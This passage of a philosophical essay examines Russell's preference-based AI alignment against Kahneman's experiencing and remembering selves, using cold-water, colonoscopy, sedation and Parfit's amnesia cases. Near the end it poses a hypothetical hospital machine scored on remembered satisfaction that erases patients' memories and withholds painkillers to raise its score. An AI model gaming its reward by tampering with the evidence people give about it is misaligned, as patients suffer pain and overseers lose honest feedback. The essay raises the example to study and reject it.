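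Some would go further and say that once we correct Harriet's preferences for bad information, we should end up with happiness. *Utility, informed preference, or happiness* argues this against Harsanyi, who favoured informed preferences over both actual preferences and happiness. Part of its case is that altruism causes double counting. If Ana wants her neighbour to be well off purely for the neighbour's sake, a total of everyone's satisfied preferences counts the neighbour's welfare once for the neighbour and again for Ana. This is a real difficulty when a machine adds up many people's preferences, but it does not apply to Ben, whose preference is about his own hand.

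Russell ends the passage with a different defence of the remembering self. The memory of a wedding day, or of an afternoon picking blackberries and making jam, can carry a person through years of drudgery. He suggests that the remembering self may be judging both the experience and how future memories of it will affect the rest of the person's life. It is presumably also the better judge of what the person will remember.

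This idea is attractive, but it fits poorly with Russell's previous argument that Harriet need not maximise any sum. The remembering self may now be maximising a longer sum, one that includes the pleasures of recollection. A hedonist could agree with this, as with Ariely and Loewenstein's similar argument. You can also know what you will remember without knowing how much pain the memory is worth.

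For preferences that remain inconsistent, Russell offers practical advice on page 27. Someone who prefers plain pizza to pineapple, sausage to plain and pineapple to sausage will be dissatisfied with whichever pizza the robot serves. But if he prefers any of them to no pizza, the robot can at least serve him one. The same approach would often work for the two selves. Ana's experiencing self enjoyed the symphony and her remembering self hated the screech, so the machine should look for another recording. Both of Ben's selves would presumably be happy to skip the third trial. The advice doesn't help when the only options are the two that the selves disagree about.

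### Choosing between two films

Russell treats choices only as evidence of a person's preferences over future lives. To explain what he means when he says that an adult has roughly consistent preferences of this kind, he asks the reader on page 26 to imagine watching two films, each showing a future life she might lead in enough detail to amount to a virtual experience. Afterwards, he claims, "you could say which you prefer, or express indifference".

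On pages 236 and 237, Russell returns to the films to explain why he does not identify preferences with everyday choices. When a careers adviser asks a school-leaver whether she would rather be a librarian or a coal miner, she may not know how she feels about coal dust, how she would make the best of either job, or whether the local mine will stay open. The films would supply this information. Russell knows nobody could carry out the test, but he thinks it has an answer, "based on who you are now", and that a clear preference would often emerge long before the films had filled in every detail.

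The test appears to favour the remembering self, an objection Russell does not discuss. The viewer gives her verdict after the films are over, looking back on each as a whole, which is how the remembering self judges. The films also show life "in a compressed form". If fifty years are squeezed into two hours, each year gets 2.4 minutes and each week less than three seconds. The experiments found duration neglect and the peak-end pattern most clearly in short episodes with a definite end that people sat through passively. Unlike a life, a film of a life is an episode of this kind.

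An invented example shows what could go wrong. In one life, Ana spends forty years at a steady 6 and her last ten at 2. In the other, she spends forty years at 3 and her last ten at 7. If each level is multiplied by the number of years spent at it, the first life totals 260 and the second 190. But if she judges the films as people judged the cold water, by averaging the peak and the end, the first scores (6 + 2) / 2 = 4 and the second (7 + 7) / 2 = 7. She chooses the second life, and it is hard to tell whether she values a happy old age or has merely overlooked the forty years before it.

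The compression would not have to be even, either. A film-maker would probably cut most of the commuting. *Can We Align AI by Having It Learn Human Preferences?*, a newcomer's response to the book, raises a similar worry that no person could take in every possible life in full and no foreseeable computer could choose among them all, so somebody has to simplify, and it isn't clear where to start. This matters for the two selves because an editor who keeps only the highlights has already decided that the long stretches in between count for little.

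The best reply on Russell's behalf is that someone has to compare the lives, and Ana cannot do it while living through a moment in one of them, because she has no access to the other. The test requires only that she compare them from outside both, not that she judge by peaks and endings. She could watch both films at full length, rewind them, and consult the hedonimeter's readings. If she cares about the sum, she can choose the film with the larger sum. On this reading, the person who decides looks at lives as wholes but can care about moments as much as she likes.

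Looking at the whole includes looking at the experience along the way as well as the outcome. On page 218, Russell imagines that Harriet wants to climb Everest. How the climb feels is part of what she prefers, so a robot that carried her to the summit would have failed her. She wants the challenge and the exultation of succeeding through her own efforts.

I think the reply succeeds against the charge of bias towards peaks and endings, provided that the viewer has the readings and enough time.

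Russell's test does less for concurrent preferences, the ones a person has during the experience. A virtual experience of the cold water would hurt, and halfway through the film the viewer might shout for it to stop. The test as Russell describes it records just what she says at the end, so her shout counts only if she remembers it and gives it weight. A machine that follows Russell's third principle could also treat the shout as evidence, since shouting is behaviour, but it would then have two verdicts again, one from during the film and one from the end.

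Another problem with "who you are now" is that someone who has virtually lived through fifty years in a monastery, and then fifty more as a trader, may no longer have the tastes she started with. If the films change her, the verdict at the end is not that of the person who began watching them.

### Learning what one wants, and coming to want something else

On page 241, Russell distinguishes preference update from preference change. In an update, Harriet is uncertain about her own preferences and learns from experience what they are, as when she tastes durian. In a change, her preferences become different without new evidence about what they were. His extreme cases are drugs and brain surgery.

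When Ben sees the chart and switches to the short trial, he has learned which trial gives him what he already wanted. That is simpler than an update, because he still wants less pain and only his belief about the trials has changed. The towel is harder to classify because two different cases look the same from the outside. If Ben had forgotten how bad the pain is and the water reminds him, his request for the towel reflects better information. If he remembered and the pain makes him want to get out, his preference has changed, and it may change back a minute after his hand is dry.

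Russell gives two reasons why preference change is a problem. The first is that it is unclear whose preferences should prevail, those Harriet has when she decides or those she will have during and after the events that follow. He notes that this dilemma arises in medicine, where people's preferences about treatment and end-of-life care often change dramatically once they are seriously ill. The second is that there seems to be no rational basis for choosing to change one's preferences. If Harriet prefers A to B, why would she undergo something that will make her choose B?

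Preferentism alone does not settle whether a person's present preferences take priority. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism* holds that the preference view captures individual autonomy better than the happiness view, but acknowledges that the preference view might oblige a person to act against her own wishes for the sake of her future self. Russell lists this question as an open problem in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, where he refers to the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who proposes giving weight to a person's past, present and future selves.

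Two passages in *Human Compatible* support different answers. On page 241, Russell writes that his principles require machines to implement "the current preferences of current humans". He is thinking of moral standards that shift over generations, but if the phrase were applied minute by minute, the machine would hand Ben the towel as soon as he asked. On the next page, Russell retells the story of Ulysses, who wanted to hear the Sirens, so he had his sailors tie him to the mast and ordered them to ignore his pleas for release. In that case, the sailors should respect the earlier preference.

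Ulysses is an easier case than Ben. He foresaw the change, gave explicit orders about it, and would have died if the sailors had let him go. Ben merely said which trial he would rather repeat. He never asked anyone to hold his hand under, and if he is allowed to stop early, he only misses a gentle ending.

Russell proposes that machines should learn people's preferences about how their preferences change. He says these should concern the process, not the result. If Harriet says she wants to want less cake, she already prefers a future with less cake and needs help acting on that preference. An example of a preference about process is that she might want to travel, argue in a lively intellectual community, or spend time alone reflecting because she thinks it would leave her with better preferences, without knowing in advance what they would be. Russell calls such processes preference-neutral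 but admits that some people will dispute the label. He also notes that some preference-neutral processes are undesirable, such as hitting oneself on the head, which few people expect to improve their preferences.

He contrasts this with nudging, in which an employer, for example, arranges choices so that people save more for retirement. Nudging is based on the assumption that everybody wants a "longer, healthier, and better" life and on a particular definition of "better", which goes against preference autonomy. He prefers aids that make the long-term consequences of a decision easier to see. Ben's chart is such an aid if it shows him the pain and leaves the choice to him, but it becomes a nudge if the machine designs it to get him out of the water.

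The idea extends to the two selves, although Russell does not apply it to them. A night's sleep is another process that can change a person's verdict, and people may have views about when to trust it. Ana likes having good evenings to look back on, so she could tell her machine to choose music by what she says the next morning. She could also tell it to stop any painful treatment the moment she raises her hand. Ben could say beforehand whether he wants the towel on request. Because they would have set these rules themselves, the machine would have a purely preferentist reason to follow one self in some situations and the other self in others.

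But Ana has to state her rule at some time. At breakfast, she might tell the machine to ignore her complaints at the dentist's and get the work finished, while in the dentist's chair she might say that only complaints made there count. If she gives the same rule both times, the machine can follow it with some confidence. If she doesn't, the original conflict returns as a conflict between rules, and asking her which rule she prefers will produce another answer that depends on when she gives it.

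## A gentler end to a colonoscopy: more discomfort, a better memory

In the cold-water experiment, the longer trial gave the students only a gentler ending and a milder memory, but in medicine a milder memory might also do some good. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a flexible camera through the rectum and along the large bowel to look for cancer and growths that could become cancerous. Many patients need more than one, and someone who remembers the first as dreadful may not come back. If a slightly longer examination leaves a better memory, the extra discomfort could serve a goal the patient already has.

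### Pain by the minute

*Patients' Memories of Painful Medical Treatments* (Redelmeier and Kahneman, 1996) compared the pain that patients reported during a procedure with the pain they remembered. As Kahneman and colleagues describe the study, colonoscopy patients in a Toronto hospital reported their discomfort every 60 seconds and later rated the total amount of pain. The examinations lasted 23 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 13 minutes, but their length had a correlation of only 0.03 with the later ratings. The peak-end score had a correlation of 0.67.

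Kahneman and colleagues show the records of two patients, A and B. Most observers think B had the worse experience, but the peak-end rule correctly predicted that A would have the worse memory, because A's pain was much higher at the end.

Doctors neglected duration too. Their judgements of whether a patient should have had more anaesthetic had a correlation of just 0.05 with the length of the procedure. A machine that learned about pain from doctors' overall judgements would probably also neglect duration, so it would need a minute-by-minute record of the pain as well.

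### Adding a minute

In *Memories of colonoscopy*, Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003) tested whether a milder ending would leave patients with a better memory of the procedure. They randomly assigned half of 682 outpatients to a longer procedure, in which the doctor ended the examination by letting the tip of the instrument rest in the rectum for up to three minutes before taking it out. The doctor opened a sealed envelope showing the patient's group only after the instrument had gone as far as it would go, so knowing the group could not affect the earlier stages.

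The patients had given written consent to the study, but nobody told them which group they were in or whether the doctor had added anything. The staff stayed in position so that the patients would not notice.

Kahneman and colleagues say the extension added about a minute of mild discomfort. The extended procedures averaged 27.6 minutes and the standard ones 26.8, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

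| Measure | Standard | Extended | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain in the last three minutes (0 to 10) | 2.5 | 1.7 | < 0.001 |
| Remembered discomfort (0 to 10) | 4.9 | 4.4 | 0.006 |
| Rank among eight unpleasant experiences (8 is worst) | 4.6 | 4.1 | 0.002 |
| Patients who ranked it worst of the eight | 14.0% | 8.3% | 0.018 |
| Patients who later had another colonoscopy | 48% | 53% | > 0.20 |

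The improvement in memory was modest. Remembered discomfort was half a point lower, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.1 to 0.9 points, calculated from the reported standard deviations. But the added pain was small too. Pain in the standard group averaged 3.7 over 26.8 minutes, and multiplying the two gives a total of about 99. An extra minute at 1.7 would add less than 2% to that total.

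Similar changes have worked in other procedures. Hetou, Halstuch and colleagues (2021), in *A Randomized Controlled Trial of a Modified Cystoscopy Technique*, left the instrument still in the bladder for two minutes at the end of an examination. The 37 patients who had this version rated their pain at 12.0 on average afterwards, compared with 23.2 for the 45 who had the standard one. Yen, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Adding a nonpainful end to reduce pain recollection of Pap smear screening*, added a painless step to the end of a cervical screening test. The women who had it recalled less pain both five minutes and a year later.

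### Do patients with better memories come back?

Redelmeier and colleagues used billing records to see who had another colonoscopy over a median of 5.3 years. In the direct comparison, the odds of returning were 18% higher after the extended procedure, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 13% lower to 59% higher. After the researchers adjusted for previous colonoscopies, the reason for the examination and its findings, the odds were 41% higher, with an interval from 2% to 96% higher. Armitage (2025), in *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule*, says return rates were significantly higher, but only the adjusted increase was statistically significant.

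Adjusting made sense because, by chance, the extended group had fewer people who were likely to return anyway (41% had had a colonoscopy before, compared with 47% of the standard group). But the researchers chose the three factors because those factors predicted returning in the same data, and the lower end of the adjusted interval is barely above zero, so the result is promising but needs to be replicated.

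The benefit appeared mainly among patients who otherwise seemed unlikely to return. In that group, 43% came back after the extended procedure and 32% after the standard one, about one more return for every nine patients. Among those who seemed likely to return, the figures were 72% and 71%.

The trial also gives some support to Kahneman's view that choices follow memory. The pain that patients reported during the examination did not significantly predict whether they returned, but their later ratings did. Of those who ranked colonoscopy the worst of the eight experiences, 45% came back, compared with 64% of those who ranked it the least bad.

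Not all larger studies of screening find such a link. Power, Wooldrage and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of patient-reported factors of endoscopic screening experience on attendance*, followed people in Britain who had a flexible sigmoidoscopy, a shorter examination of the lower bowel. Among those who needed a repeat, 8.3% of people who had reported quite a lot of pain or severe pain failed to attend, compared with 7.3% of those who had reported none. Few people missed the appointment, so a sizeable effect could have gone undetected, and the repeat usually took place about a month later, when the reason for it was still fresh in their minds. Power and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which 65% of people who declined a five-year follow-up blamed pain and unpleasantness.

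The cervical screening trial found that women were more willing to be tested again, but women who say they are willing may not attend. A newer trial of the same idea, listed on the website of the cancer charity OCRA as *Ameliorated Pap Tests and Cervical Cancer Screening Participation*, began in March 2026 and is due to finish in December 2030.

### Three reasons for the extra minute

Suppose a machine controls the instrument during Ana's colonoscopy. It has finished the examination and can withdraw the instrument now or leave it in for another minute. Ana would rather have it out. The machine might leave it in because a good memory matters in itself, because the memory will make her more likely to return for screening, or because she would consent if asked.

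Redelmeier and colleagues suggest that some memories are worth improving because they are "inherently unpleasant". If Ana has told the machine that she would accept a little discomfort to avoid a bad memory, it has a purely preferentist reason to wait. If it waits because bad memories are bad for people, whatever they prefer, it is making a separate judgement about what is good for her. There is also little evidence for this benefit, because the trial measured how unpleasant patients thought the examination had been, not how often they thought about it later or whether the memory upset them.

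Screening is a stronger reason, since Ana probably wants to avoid dying of bowel cancer. If she wants to keep up her examinations and knows that she puts off anything she remembers as painful, the machine can add the minute to help her do what she already wants. That reason is also purely preferentist, unless the machine gives her health more weight than she does. Armitage notes that earlier diagnosis could also save money for the care of other patients. Their preferences may matter to a machine that serves everyone, but they are not evidence that Ana wants the extra minute.

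The machine would have to find out what she wants, because a gentler ending could just as easily bring back someone who had weighed the facts and decided against more screening. It also can't justify the extra minute by counting pain alone. If one more patient returns for every nine given the gentler ending, the added minutes cause about 15 points of pain per additional return, and the next colonoscopy causes about 99 more. The justification depends on the value of screening, which will be small for some returns because, as Redelmeier and colleagues note, not every patient needs a repeat.

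The machine can still serve Ana's informed preference even though it is deliberately changing what she remembers. Ben's chart corrected his memory, whereas the extra minute makes an examination seem better although it was slightly longer. But an abrupt ending doesn't leave an accurate memory either. Patients in the standard group reported average pain of 3.7 and then remembered a discomfort of 4.9, while the extended group reported 3.5 and remembered 4.4. The two scales were worded differently, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no reason to treat the usual memory as the true one. If Ana wants an accurate record to help her decide about the next examination, the machine can save her ratings and show them to her.

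The claim that Ana would consent is purely preferentist as long as it is a prediction about her, not a judgement about what a sensible patient ought to accept. But that prediction may be false.

### What the patients were not asked

Of the 733 people Redelmeier and colleagues approached, 682 agreed to take part in the study, but they might not have agreed to a longer examination for the sake of a better memory. People who compare a long and a short episode of pain side by side usually pick the short one, but a patient who also knew about the possible effect on screening might choose differently.

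Not telling patients also made it harder for them to act on what they wanted at the time. Kahneman and colleagues say that removing the instrument was certainly preferable to leaving it in, but a patient who thinks the examination is still going on has little reason to ask to stop. Armitage argues that the method is not even a nudge, because a nudge leaves people free to choose otherwise and these patients did not know there was anything to refuse. He concludes that prolonging a painful procedure without telling the patient fails to respect her autonomy, because the extra pain would probably matter to her.

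Armitage's other main objection is weaker. Under the doctrine of double effect, a doctor may sometimes cause a harm she foresees, but not one she intends as a means to a good result. Armitage says that the doctor here intends the extra pain as a means. But the mildness of the last minute is what improves the memory, and the method should work even better if that minute did not hurt at all, so the pain looks more like a side effect. This reply does not answer the objection about consent.

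Some of the conflict is avoidable. Armitage notes that doctors can also improve the memory by using pain relief to make the worst moment less painful, which both of Ana's selves would welcome if the drug were safe for her. Redelmeier and colleagues recommend being especially gentle at the end of a procedure. Neither approach requires the machine to hide a longer examination from her.

### Would it work if patients knew?

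No one has tested whether the extra minute still improves the memory when patients know its purpose. Armitage worries that knowing might spoil the effect, as it can with a placebo. But a placebo works largely through what the patient expects, whereas the last minute of the extended procedure really is milder. In the cold-water experiment, many students chose the longer trial even though they knew it was longer. Still, people give length more weight when something draws their attention to it, as an explanation of the extra minute would.

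Miller and colleagues (2005), in *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect*, propose a compromise between full disclosure and secrecy called "authorized deception", in which researchers warn people beforehand that they will misdescribe part of a study and let them decide whether to take part. Martin and Katz (2010), in *Inclusion of authorized deception in the informed consent process*, tried this with 40 volunteers. They applied a moisturiser that they called a painkiller and secretly turned down a heat source to make the cream seem to work. They then compared it with an ordinary cream at the same heat level. The fake painkiller lowered pain ratings by 1.05 points among people who had received the warning and 1.40 among those who had not.

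The difference was not statistically significant. But if each group had 20 people, the 95% confidence interval for the loss runs from about −0.9 to 1.6 points, so the warning could have removed much of the placebo effect. Still, the people who were warned showed a clear placebo effect, and most preferred having been warned.

Ana's machine has to weigh a similar loss. With the dishwasher, waiting for her answer had no downside, but here asking might weaken the benefit. Suppose the better memory is worth 10 to her, the extra minute is worth −2, and the machine puts the chance that she would agree at 0.7. If she would have refused, acting in secret is worth −12 to her, because she does not want her memory managed without her knowledge. Going ahead without asking has an expected value of 0.7 × 8 − 0.3 × 12 = 2. If the machine asks, and a fraction k of the memory's benefit survives, the expected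 value is 0.7 × (10k − 2). With these invented numbers, asking is better whenever k is more than about 0.49. In Martin and Katz's experiment, the corresponding fraction was 1.05 / 1.40 = 0.75, though for a different effect and with a wide margin of error.

When she books the examination, Ana could also permit the machine to change the last three minutes without telling her on the day, provided that the discomfort stays mild and the machine withdraws the instrument as soon as she asks. The machine would then have a purely preferentist reason to add the minute, and she would not have to think about it during the examination.

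They would still have to agree on when the machine tells her what it did. Martin and Katz explained the deception as soon as the test was over. If the machine did the same, the explanation might spoil the memory before the memory could help her return. If it waited until after her next colonoscopy, she would have decided to have that one without knowing how the machine had influenced her. She can choose between these options in advance only if the machine tells her that it is trying to influence her decision to come back.

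## Pain that nobody remembers: amnesia, sedation and the forgotten holiday

Doctors could improve the colonoscopy patients' memory of their pain, but some people don't remember a pain at all, so their remembering self can't judge it. *Back to Bentham?*, by Kahneman and colleagues, describes a man with severe amnesia who owns two toasters, an example suggested by Paul Romer. The toaster on the right works normally. The one on the left gives him an electric shock when he takes out the toast, and he gasps and pulls his hand away. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he has no preference between the toasters. If he picks one at random each morning, he gets about 180 shocks a year.

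The two toasters have the same decision utility for him, although one of them hurts. A machine that learned only from his choices would never detect this. Suppose it starts with a probability of 0.1 that the left toaster hurts him. He picks that toaster half the time whether it hurts or not, so the probability stays at 0.1 no matter how many of his choices the machine observes.

Now suppose the machine also detects gasps, and assigns a gasp a probability of 0.9 if the toaster hurts and 0.05 if it does not. After one gasp, the probability that the toaster hurts rises to 0.67, and after two it is 0.97. Both machines learn from behaviour, as Russell's third principle requires, but the first uses too narrow a definition of behaviour.

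There is some evidence that an observer can judge a patient's pain. Kahneman and colleagues report that, for 53 colonoscopy patients, someone in the room estimated the discomfort every minute. The peak-end average of those estimates correlated at 0.71 with the patients' own later ratings.

### Sedation without memory

Sedation can put almost anyone in a similar position for a few minutes. Midazolam, a common sedative, reduces anxiety, makes people drowsy and stops them from forming memories, but it does not relieve pain. According to *Dexmedetomidine versus Midazolam in Procedural Sedation*, it can even make pain feel worse, and doctors generally accept that they should never use such sedatives without separate pain relief.

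Andreassen, Nielsen and colleagues (2025) studied a newer, shorter-acting drug of the same family in *Remimazolam for procedural sedation in the emergency department*. They followed 103 patients at a Danish hospital, many of whom needed a dislocated joint or broken bone put back into place. The staff saw signs of pain, such as moaning or grimacing, in 41% of the patients. Ten minutes after waking, all but two of the 103 said they did not remember any pain. So about 40 people had shown signs of pain that they did not remember. The staff rated every procedure a "success for all of the involved", although a few had not worked.

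The staff also gave opioids when they expected a procedure to hurt, so the study does not show that they were careless about pain. A moan from a sedated patient does not always prove that she felt something. But the people who gave the drug also judged how well the sedation had gone and asked the patients whether they were satisfied, and a patient who remembers nothing is unlikely to complain.

Forgetting also makes later reports of pain hard to interpret. In *A study of patient‐reported pain during bone marrow aspiration and biopsy*, patients reported pain from every procedure done under local anaesthetic alone, compared with 29.1% of those in which they also had midazolam. The patients who went without midazolam had medical reasons to avoid it, so the groups were not alike. Even if they had been, we could not tell whether midazolam had reduced the pain or made patients forget it unless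 someone had recorded the pain as it happened.

Watching for winces has limits too, because for some operations the anaesthetist paralyses the patient's muscles, leaving her unable to grimace or pull away. *General Anesthesia* describes a way round this, the isolated forearm technique. Before giving the paralysing drug, the anaesthetist inflates a cuff around the upper arm to keep the drug out of the forearm, and then asks the patient to squeeze a hand. Across 22 studies reviewed in *Ketamine Across the Dose–State Continuum*, 393 of 1,131 patients who seemed to be anaesthetised responded at least once.

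An anaesthetised patient who squeezes her hand when asked has heard and understood the request, but she may not be in pain. Consciousness during anaesthesia rarely leaves an explicit memory, so asking patients afterwards would miss most of it. A machine that relied on facial expressions would miss it too, and would be wrong to take a paralysed patient's calm face as a sign that she is comfortable.

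### The forgotten holiday

Kahneman's best-known question about forgetting concerns pleasure. He asked his audience whether they would still choose the same next holiday if, at the end of it, someone would destroy all their photographs and give them a drug that erased the trip from memory. In *The remembering self vs the experiencing self*, Pollock (2012) says he would like to hike a coastal trail in Newfoundland, but would be inclined to pick a tropical beach if he were going to forget the trip.

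A change of answer like this can come from a single set of preferences, though Kahneman takes it as a sign of conflict between the two selves. Suppose Ana values a hiking holiday at 6 for how it feels and 5 for the memory, and a beach holiday at 8 for how it feels and 1 for the memory. She prefers hiking by 11 to 9, but without the memories she prefers the beach by 8 to 6. Her answer changes because the question removes something she wanted. For a machine, the question is mainly useful for finding out how much her choice depends on the memory.

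Kahneman himself doubts that memories deserve so much weight. He calls a three-week trip to Antarctica the best holiday he ever had, but estimates that he spent about 25 minutes thinking about it over the next four years. Looking through his 600 photographs would have taken another hour. The trip itself lasted roughly 20,000 waking minutes. This comparison makes sense only if, as a hedonist would say, a memory is worth only the time someone spends enjoying it. But someone may want to have seen Antarctica, and to know that she has, even if she seldom thinks about it.

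In the first study of *Preferences for experienced versus remembered happiness*, Mogilner and Norton (2018) asked 1,145 Americans to choose between feeling happy during a period and feeling happy when they looked back on it.

| Period | Chose happiness at the time |
|---|---|
| Their whole life | 79% |
| The next year | 65% |
| Today | 48% |
| The next hour | 49% |

Impatience did not explain the difference. When people chose for an hour in the last year of their life, so that the memories would come as late as for a whole life, they still split about evenly. In another study, students chose for a one-week holiday marked on a calendar. Of those who saw a calendar of one month, 77% chose happiness at the time, compared with 60% of those who saw a calendar of the whole year, where the week looked shorter.

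So a machine that asked Ana every hour what she wanted could build a life quite unlike the one she would choose if asked about her life as a whole. Her answer about the whole is a global preference, a preference about the shape of a life or a large part of it. The machine would learn little about pain from either kind of answer, because the people in these studies were choosing between two sorts of happiness.

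People seem to disagree about pain they won't remember. Pollock reports that Kahneman, like many others, would accept an operation without anaesthetic if he were sure to forget it. Pollock does not share this intuition and describes himself as protective of his experiencing self.

### Ten hours yesterday or one hour today

The philosopher Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagines having an operation that is safe but very painful. He can't have an anaesthetic because he has to cooperate with the surgeon. Afterwards the hospital gives patients a drug that makes them forget the last few hours. He wakes up in bed, unable to remember whether he has had the operation. The nurse knows that he is one of two patients, but not which one. Either he had a ten-hour operation yesterday, the longest ever performed, or he will have a one-hour operation later today.

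While the nurse goes to check, the patient hopes that he is the one who suffered for ten hours. Parfit thinks most people would hope the same. He also thinks the amnesia doesn't explain this preference, because it persists in a second version in which the patient remembers being in pain but not for how long. In that version, the patient would rather have had five hours of pain yesterday than two hours yesterday and another hour to come.

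The example gives reason to distrust a verdict made after the pain has gone. The patient who still has an hour of pain ahead is frightened, although he knows that he will forget it. Parfit compares him to someone about to die who learns that her death will be painful. She will not remember the pain either, but nobody would tell her that it therefore doesn't matter. Some writers argue that pain is nothing to fear if the sufferer has no memories of her life during it and no memory of it afterwards. Parfit calls this controversial, and it would not apply to his patient, who keeps all his memories during the operation.

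Yet once the pain is over, people may not mind it at all. Parfit imagines learning that he has just had a month of agony and that someone has made him forget it. He would be sorry to have lost the month, but he would regard the agony itself with "complete indifference".

Parfit points out that nobody can act on a preference about the past, but a machine that predicts such a preference can act on it in advance. Suppose that on Monday a machine must book Ana either a painful ten-hour operation on Tuesday or a painful one-hour operation on Wednesday afternoon, and that both would cure her equally well. If it asks her on Monday, she chooses the one-hour operation. But if its designers score it by how pleased she is on Wednesday morning, it will score higher by booking the ten-hour operation, because by then she will be relieved to have it behind her. She would suffer nine extra hours of pain,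 and on Wednesday morning she would sincerely prefer what the machine had done.

### Wanting the pain to stop

Ana on Tuesday does object to the ten hours, because while the operation lasts she wants the pain to stop. This is a concurrent preference, like Ben's wish for the towel, and a preferentist can count it like any other preference. The man with the toasters has one too. At breakfast he does not care which toaster he uses, but for a moment after he touches the left one he badly wants the shock to end.

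Counting these preferences lets a preferentist give weight to the experiencing self without becoming a hedonist. The shock matters because the man wants it to stop. The preferentist and the hedonist disagree when someone is in pain and does not want it to stop, like a runner who enjoys the burn in her legs on the last hill. The hedonist has to count the burn as bad, even if the pleasure outweighs it, but the preferentist has no reason to.

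A machine therefore has to find out what a wince means. Kahneman and colleagues mention that people learn to like chilli peppers. If Ana gasps at a hot curry and takes another spoonful, the second spoonful is better evidence of her preference than the gasp. The machine also has to find out what the person wants to stop. A patient with a dislocated shoulder may want the pain to stop but the doctor to carry on, so the machine should try more pain relief before it ends the procedure.

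The toaster case is easy because a preferentist can solve it without concurrent preferences. If the machine tells the man each morning that the left toaster gives shocks, he will surely use the other one, so his informed preference agrees with his wish during the shock. Concurrent preferences matter more when somebody knows the facts and still accepts the pain, as Kahneman would have done with his operation. Informed preference alone would let the surgeon proceed without an anaesthetic. If the machine also counts what Kahneman would want during the operation, it has a reason to object, though how much that should count against his earlier consent is a separate problem.

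### Does every pain bring a wish that it stop?

If people have some pains without wishing them to stop, the preferentist has no grounds for calling those pains bad. That seems right for what neurologists call pain asymbolia, a rare condition in which people recognise that they are in pain but are not bothered by it. If they truly don't mind the pain, it is not obvious that there is any reason to stop it.

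A harder case is someone who suffers but is too confused to think about it, as a heavily sedated patient might be. She can probably want the pain to stop without having a thought such as "I wish this would end". If wanting did require such a thought, she might not want the pain to stop, and a preferentist would have to ignore what looks like real suffering. Kahneman and colleagues describe pain as a "stop" signal, which evolved to interrupt whatever is doing the harm, such as putting weight on an injured foot. On this view, part of what makes a feeling unpleasant is that it pushes the person to get away from it, and this can happen even in a patient who cannot form a sentence.

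A hedonist may object that the preferentist who gives this answer has adopted hedonism under another name, because if every unpleasant feeling includes an urge to escape it, counting concurrent preferences comes close to measuring how unpleasant each moment is. The two theories still differ over pains that people welcome and over wishes that have nothing to do with feelings. But for plain suffering, an AI following either theory would almost always do the same thing, though for different reasons.

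Setting the standard for a preference so low also creates a practical risk of mistaking reflexes for preferences. People pull a hand away from a shock partly by reflex, and a reflex can happen without any feeling. The AI should treat a withdrawn hand as strong evidence of a wish to get away, not as the wish itself.

### Does the wish count once she has forgotten it?

Parfit points out that we want some things only if we will still want them when the time comes. He may want to swim when the moon rises, for example, but only if he still feels like swimming then. If he doesn't, keeping him out of the water does not let him down. Other desires have no such condition. He imagines meeting a stranger on a train and strongly wanting her to succeed in life, though he knows he will soon stop thinking about her. He wants her to succeed whether or not he remembers her.

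The wish for a pain to stop is unconditional. A man getting a shock from a toaster wants the shock to end now, whether or not he will remember it tomorrow.

It is less clear whether an unconditional desire still gives anyone a reason to act after it has gone. Parfit's example is a man who spends fifty years trying to save Venice and then stops caring about the city. Should he keep paying into the Venice fund for the sake of his earlier self? This question is hard for theories on which a good life is one that fulfils the person's desires. It mostly doesn't arise for pain, because nobody can satisfy yesterday's wish for yesterday's pain to stop. The machine has to decide before or during the operation, when the patient will have the wish or already has it. It must not ignore the wish just because the wish will be gone by the evening.

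Parfit also finds it plausible that a strong desire counts for more if it lasts longer. If that holds for the desire to be out of pain, ten hours of wanting the operation to end count for more than one hour. The preferentist would then have a reason to care about how long pain lasts, which the remembering self tends to neglect.

### Why a machine might erase memories

Suppose designers score a hospital sedation machine by how satisfied patients are when they look back. The machine can give a painkiller, a drug that prevents memories from forming, or neither. The numbers are invented.

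| What the machine gives | Pain during the procedure (0 to 10) | Satisfaction afterwards (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7 | 3 |
| Painkiller | 2 | 8 |
| Amnesic drug | 7 | 9 |
| Both | 2 | 9 |

The machine scores highest by making sure that patients forget. Pain affects its score only through memory, so once patients forget, the painkiller adds nothing, and the machine leaves it out if it costs anything or slows the procedure. The machine can do this without any ill will towards the patients.

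The gentler ending to a colonoscopy also changed how patients remembered the procedure, but the last minutes really were milder. With the amnesic drug, the patient's rating no longer depends on the experience at all. A machine with stronger tools could go further, leaving Ana at home for a fortnight and giving her a vivid memory of hiking in Newfoundland.

A preferentist can object that the machine has treated evidence as the goal. In an assistance game, the machine uses what the patient says afterwards only to estimate her payoff. If it has wiped her memory, she will say she is satisfied whether or not the procedure hurt, so her answer is no evidence of whether it did. A machine that accounts for this gains nothing by tampering, and would do better to record her moans and grimaces. This defence works only if the designers have built the machine to satisfy her preferences rather than maximise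 her rating.

The false holiday involves no pain, so the objection to it is different. If Ana wanted to hike the trail, a memory of hiking it does not give her what she wanted, however much she enjoys the memory. Parfit describes a similar case, in which someone's strongest desire is to solve a scientific problem, and he wrongly believes for the rest of his life that he has solved it. A hedonist has to say that this is as good for him as solving it, because the two feel the same, but if what counts is getting what he wanted, his life has gone worse.

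These arguments depend on what Ana wants, and she might want to forget. Some people who are terrified of the dentist would be glad not to remember the treatment, and a purely preferentist machine could give them the drug along with proper pain relief. It should first tell them about one drawback. *Dexmedetomidine versus Midazolam in Procedural Sedation* notes that such patients may be trying to overcome their fear by gradually getting used to treatment, and they learn nothing from a visit they cannot remember.

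The machine also has to ask Ana before it gives her the drug. If it erases the memory first and asks for permission afterwards, she will probably be as indifferent as Parfit was to his month of agony, and her approval won't show that she would have agreed beforehand.

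## Adding up the moments: Kahneman's measure of happiness and why he gave it up

A hospital machine scored on the ratings patients give afterwards can raise its score by making them forget their pain. Forgetting would not help if its designers scored it on how each minute felt, because the pain would already have been counted. This approach follows the experiencing self. The machine measures how every moment feels, adds up the measurements, and chooses whatever gives the best total.

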